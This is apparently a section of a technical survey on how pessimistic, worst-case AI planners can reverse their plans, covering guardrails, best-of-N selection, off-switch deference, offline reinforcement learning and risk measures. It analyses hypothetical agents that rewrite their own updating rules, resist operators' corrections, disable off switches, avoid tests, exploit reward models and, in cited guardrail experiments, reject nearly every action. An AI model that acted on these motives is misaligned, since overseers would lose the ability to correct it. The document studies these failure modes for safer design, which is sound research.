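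Between rounds of training, the agent faces a single world-model, so with ordinary discounting it has no reason to abandon its plan. That can change when the adversary retrains. In the example with the alarm, suppose a model's loss is the negative logarithm of its weight before normalisation, and the adversary can choose any model whose loss is within 2.3 of the lowest. Model 3 starts out 12 times less likely than model 1, so its loss is higher by $\ln12\approx2.5$ and the adversary cannot use it. After the alarm, the difference is only $\ln1.2\approx0.2$. The adversary can now switch to model 3, and the retrained agent gives up the bold act it had planned.

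## Consequences for the design of cautious AI

A reversal can do damage if the designers have shown only that a whole plan is safe, because their argument then covers only an agent that carries the plan out. If they have shown that each action is safe when the agent takes it, the agent's earlier plans do not matter.

### Safe steps and safe plans

In the urn example, suppose that harm means winning nothing and that yellow pays 1. Overseers correctly find that the black plan ends in harm with probability $1/3$ under every model, and they approve it. But after learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent bets on red instead of following the approved plan. It then causes harm if the ball is black, and the probability of black can be as high as $2/3$.

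Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem avoids this problem because it concerns only the agent's next action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives another single-step guarantee. A separate program, called a guardrail, weights a list of theories about the world by Bayes' rule and checks each action before the agent takes it. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories. The guardrail estimates an action's risk as the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory, and blocks the action if this estimate exceeds a threshold. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is never below the true risk of any action, however long the agent runs.

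No reversal can break this guarantee, because it places no conditions on plans. But the risk accumulates over many actions. Bengio and colleagues note that if each action has a 0.1 chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one of 25 actions causes harm is about 0.93. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent would require a threshold of about 0.0004 per action.

Checking single steps can also block a good plan. After "not yellow", the worst-case probability of winning nothing is 1 for a bet on black and $2/3$ for a bet on red. A guardrail with a threshold of $1/2$ would block both, although an agent committed to the black plan has only a $1/3$ probability of winning nothing. If harm takes time to develop, the risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the guardrail would also have to predict the agent's reversals.

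Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward is too high. The agent could pull an arm up to 25 times and did not know which of 1,024 possible rules set the rewards. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Since all the rules start with equal weight, a 95 per cent guarantee would need $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005, which is in the range where the guardrail rejects almost every action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem.

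A designer who needs a guarantee for a whole plan can look for a policy that is best from every starting state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* compares such policies with subgame-perfect equilibria in game theory, which prescribe good play even in parts of a game that the players never reach. An agent with such a policy can still act sensibly if a mistake puts it in an unexpected state, which may not be true of an agent whose policy is best from only one starting state.

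### Pessimism about a single choice

Some uses of pessimism involve no later plan that the agent could abandon. One example is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. As $N$ grows, accuracy rises at first and then falls, because at large $N$ the highest-scoring answer often exploits a flaw in the reward model.

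Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduce the score of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so they select the answer with the highest value of

$$\text{score}-k\times\text{prediction error},$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the caution. They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and up to 512 answers per question. The network trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N=512$, in per cent.

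| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

In one case, caution moved a long but wrong answer from first to 996th out of 1,000. On the two harder benchmarks, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer. Much of the gain there probably comes from not relying on a poor reward model. Yu and colleagues also argue that an earlier method is too conservative because it keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the language model's usual output.

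Dynamic inconsistency cannot affect this method as long as each question is separate from the others. But an agent that used the method to choose every step of a long task could still undo at a later step what it began at an earlier one.

### Would the agent bind itself or resist its operators?

A sophisticated worst-case planner would pay up to $1/3$ to bind itself to the black plan. An AI agent might do something similar by rewriting its own updating rule or by starting another program to carry out its plan. For it to have this motive and act on it, four things must be true:

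- Its set of models is not rectangular for the news it expects.
- It foresees that it will change its mind.
- It can take some action that fixes its later choices, and its models describe what that action does.
- The action costs less than the agent expects to gain.

Designers can block the conclusion at any of these points, for instance by denying the agent access to its own code.

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) discusses a similar motive in an artificial general intelligence whose preferences change over time. Such an agent might force its later self to act as it now wants, or withhold information so that the later self has reason to defer to the earlier self's better judgement. Withholding information would not work if the later self could face more situations than the earlier one could give instructions for.

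By contrast, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) finds that some agents that maximise expected utility will not modify themselves. These agents must account for the effects of self-modification and judge the future by their current utility function. If such an agent uses one model and updates by Bayes' rule, it has little reason to interfere with its later self, which will do what the agent would choose now. This reason does not apply to a worst-case planner, whose later self may use a different worst model, though this is an inference from the urn example and not a result in the paper. Keeping an agent unaware that it can modify itself is not a safe remedy, because the paper also finds that such an agent may modify itself by accident.

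The urn example also suggests how a worst-case planner would react if its operators wanted to replace its set of models with the set's rectangular hull. Suppose yellow pays 1 and the agent judges the change before the draw, using its original set.

| Agent | Left alone | With the hull | Would pay to prevent the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, no coin | $1/3$ | $1/3$ | $0$ |
| Sophisticated, with a binding coin toss | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | $0$ |
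| Bound to the black plan, no coin | $2/3$ | $1/3$ | up to $1/3$ |

Only the agent that reliably keeps its plan stands to lose from interference. An infra-Bayesian agent is in the same position, since it also expects $2/3$ if nobody interferes. Making an agent keep its plans therefore removes a motive for self-modification but gives it a motive to resist its operators. An ordinary agent with one model can have the same motive, so dynamic inconsistency is not the main source of the problem.

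An agent may still accept correction if it treats the correction as information. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot aims to do what a human prefers but is unsure what that is. It can act, do nothing, or propose the action and let the human decide. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between $-40$ and 60, and is 0 if the assistant does nothing. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. Asking her first has an expected utility of $0.6\times30=18$, because she will refuse if she would dislike the hotel, and there is a 0.6 chance that she would like it, with an average utility of 30 if she does.

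Neth argues that an agent with several models, or one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, might not defer, because it does not always value information. But a worst-case planner would still defer in the original game. If Alice approves exactly the bookings that are good for her, asking always yields the larger of the booking's utility and 0, so it is at least as good as the alternatives under every model.

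This changes if the planner doubts Alice's judgement. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and $-10$ with probability 0.2, and Alice judges it correctly with probability $q$. Acting at once is worth 6, and asking is worth $10q-2$. If the planner considers every $q$ from 0.5 to 1 possible, asking is worth only 3 in the worst case, so it acts without asking. An agent with a single model, in which $q$ is 0.9, would value asking at 7 and would ask.

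*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the case for deference weakens if the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident about its goal. The example suggests that pessimism about the overseer can weaken it too. *The Off-Switch Game* adds another limitation: a robot that can learn about the human's preferences elsewhere may disable its off switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

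### Would it avoid tests, monitoring or data?

Neth's argument applies more directly to information that the agent itself must act on. I. J. Good's theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. The sophisticated planner does neither with its set of models, and would pay up to $1/3$ to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow.

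The motive may be weak in practice. Suppose a sensor makes the announcement only one time in ten, and otherwise the agent bets on "black or yellow" as it prefers. Its worst-case value is then

$$0.9\times\tfrac23+0.1\times\tfrac13=\tfrac{19}{30},$$

so it would pay no more than $1/30$ to switch the sensor off. It also has no objection to a sensor that reports the exact colour, because it could then always win. Harmful news settles some of the uncertainty but leaves the agent with a bet that it had been hedging.

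A cautious agent could want to avoid a test that rules out one outcome and leaves the rest ambiguous. Monitoring, by contrast, informs the operators rather than the agent. It does not change the agent's set of models, so dynamic inconsistency alone gives the agent no reason to hide. The agent may have other reasons to hide if it expects the operators to act on what they see.

A worst-case planner can also be indifferent to data, as in Grünwald and Halpern's prediction task. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) point out that it would ignore signals of unknown reliability. Such an agent would not obstruct a test but would learn nothing from the result.

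Making the set rectangular removes the agent's motive to avoid the announcement about the urn, because with the hull the best available bet is worth $1/3$ whether or not the agent hears the announcement. An infra-Bayesian agent has no such motive either, since it can hear the announcement and still carry out the black plan.

### Does pessimism make the agent too timid?

Using the hull as a remedy can make an agent too pessimistic, since it values the urn plan that guarantees $2/3$ at 0. Offline reinforcement learning gives some practical evidence about how much pessimism hurts performance, although its algorithms are not designed to prevent reversals. In this field, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out during training. Most methods penalise actions that the data do not cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*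 (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as planning for the worst model that fits the data, and compares it with averaging over such models.

In their first example, the data cover only one arm of a two-armed slot machine, and that arm pays 1 with probability 0.5. With a large enough penalty, the agent never tries the other arm. If that other arm pays 1 with probability 0.9, the agent gives up an average of 40 over 100 pulls. An agent that averages over its models tries the unknown arm, keeps using it if it is better, and loses only a little during the brief trial if it is worse.

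Their algorithm, Neubay, does this for simulated robots, using 100 learned models. It set new records on 7 of 33 datasets but had a lower average score than the best pessimistic method in each of four groups of tasks. Neubay averaged 80.1 against 83.6 in the largest group, and 28.8 against 64.9 in a group of maze tasks. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor-quality data, 5 of 7 with medium-quality data and moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 with medium-quality data that covered few situations.

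Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to their own algorithm. In the largest group, a small penalty hardly changed the average score, but the largest penalty reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. On one dataset, though, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Pessimism can therefore be useful, but how much an agent can use before its performance suffers depends heavily on the data.

These systems also have fewer opportunities to reverse a plan. An agent that keeps the policy it learned in training without recalculating it carries out its plan much as a resolute agent would. Reversals can return when designers retrain the agent on new data with a new margin of error. An agent that averages over its models and updates the weights by Bayes' rule does not have this problem, because its average is a single model.

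### Other ways to be cautious

An agent could minimise its worst-case regret instead of maximising its worst-case utility. For the urn, regret is the difference between winning and losing whenever the agent bets on the wrong colour. The payment for yellow does not affect regret, because the agent gets it under either plan.

| Worst-case expected regret | Black | Red |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |
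| After "not yellow", updating every model | $1$ | $2/3$ |
| After "not yellow", also weighting models by how well they predicted the news | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The agent plans to bet on black but now switches to red whatever yellow pays. The last row uses a rule from *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) that removes the reversal here, but not in general. The paper cites Epstein and Le Breton's result that, under minimal assumptions, every rule other than maximising expected utility leads to dynamic inconsistency.

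Regret also depends on which alternatives the agent counts. As the agent acts, some plans become impossible, and in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) consider whether it should still count those plans when measuring regret. They give conditions under which a form of dynamic consistency holds if it does. The agent's choices then depend on opportunities it no longer has, a drawback shared by resolute planning.

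Minimising regret does have an advantage in learning from data. Che and colleagues use it because it penalises an agent for ignoring a signal that might have been useful. In their simplest case, two states are equally likely, and a signal indicates the true one with an unknown probability between $1/2$ and 1. After one signal, the agent gives the indicated state a probability of $3/4$. The squared distance between this and the correct probability is $1/16$ whether the signal is perfect or worthless.

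The agent eventually learns the truth if it keeps receiving informative signals of a fixed kind. Its error after $n$ signals shrinks roughly as $e^{-C\sqrt n}$, whereas the error of an agent that knew the signals' reliability would shrink exponentially in $n$. To square a small error, the cautious agent therefore needs about four times as much data, while the informed agent needs about twice as much. The cautious agent also has to fix its rule for interpreting signals before it sees them. If it minimised regret afresh after seeing the data, Nature could fit the reliability to what the agent saw, and the worst-case regret would not fall as $n$ grew. The guarantee therefore holds only if the agent keeps to its original plan.

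Risk measures are another substitute for worst-case planning. Conditional value at risk, for example, is the average result over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst half. It needs only one model, but it can still cause reversals. Suppose the urn holds 30 balls of each of three colours and yellow pays 1. If the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it can either bet on black, which pays 1 if it wins, or take a sure payment of 0.2. Before the agent learns this, the worst half of outcomes averages 1/3 if it plans to bet and 0.2 if it plans to take the payment, so it plans to bet. After it learns that the ball is not yellow, the worst half of outcomes from betting averages 0, so it takes the payment instead.

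| Average of the worst half | Bet on black | Take 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | $1/3$ | $0.2$ |
| After "not yellow" | $0$ | $0.2$ |

The agent plans to bet and then takes the payment. This happens because averaging the worst half of outcomes amounts to letting Nature double the probability of bad ones, and the resulting set of models is not rectangular. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) describe the usual remedy, which is to apply the risk measure again at each step. The agent then values this problem at 0.2 from the start, plans to take the payment, and does so. This makes it consistent, but it gives up the plan to bet, which the original measure valued at $1/3$. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes nested measures of this kind as hard to interpret. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making under Risk* (2026) calls measures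 of the total result "resolute".

Shapiro and Li also show how to construct later risk measures that support a given policy, as long as no other policy is uniformly better. These measures depend only on events in which the policy does at least as well as the others. Like Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rule, they preserve the plan by selecting what supports it.

The remaining option is to average the models into one and make the utility function cautious. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends

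$$u(w)=1-e^{-aw},$$

where $w$ is the agent's wealth and a larger $a$ means more caution. With $a=0.01$ per dollar, the agent prefers 40 dollars for certain to an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. Forethought's main aim is to make it cheap to pay misaligned AIs not to rebel, and it notes that an agent with too large an $a$ might steal a small sum instead of working for a larger but less certain one.

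Such an agent passes the tests that the worst-case planner fails. It maximises expected utility with one model, so if it updates by Bayes' rule and judges results by final wealth, it keeps its plans and never loses by receiving free information. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) shows that if the agent discounts its rewards by a factor $\gamma$ each period, its coefficient of caution must shrink by the same factor for the agent to keep its plans. With $\gamma=0.9$, the coefficient must fall to about 35 per cent of its original value after ten periods. An agent that went back to the original coefficient would be more cautious than it had planned to be.

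Training can produce this kind of caution, but unevenly. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four language models to imitate copies of themselves that had been given a written description of a risk-averse character. When the question format changed, the best versions of two models chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, against 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the original format. Another model was too cautious on every question that called for fine judgement. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which could bring back the reversals Strotz studied if they do not discount future rewards at a constant rate.

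A cautious utility function also treats known probabilities and guessed ones alike, so using it to guard against an unlikely model in which everything goes wrong makes the agent very cautious about known risks too. Suppose an action yields 0.8 unless such a model is true, in which case it yields nothing, and a safe alternative yields 0.5. If the model has a weight of 5 per cent, the agent chooses the safe alternative only if $a$ is above about 5.6. An agent that cautious would also prefer a certain 0.13 to a fair coin toss that yields 1 on heads and nothing on tails.
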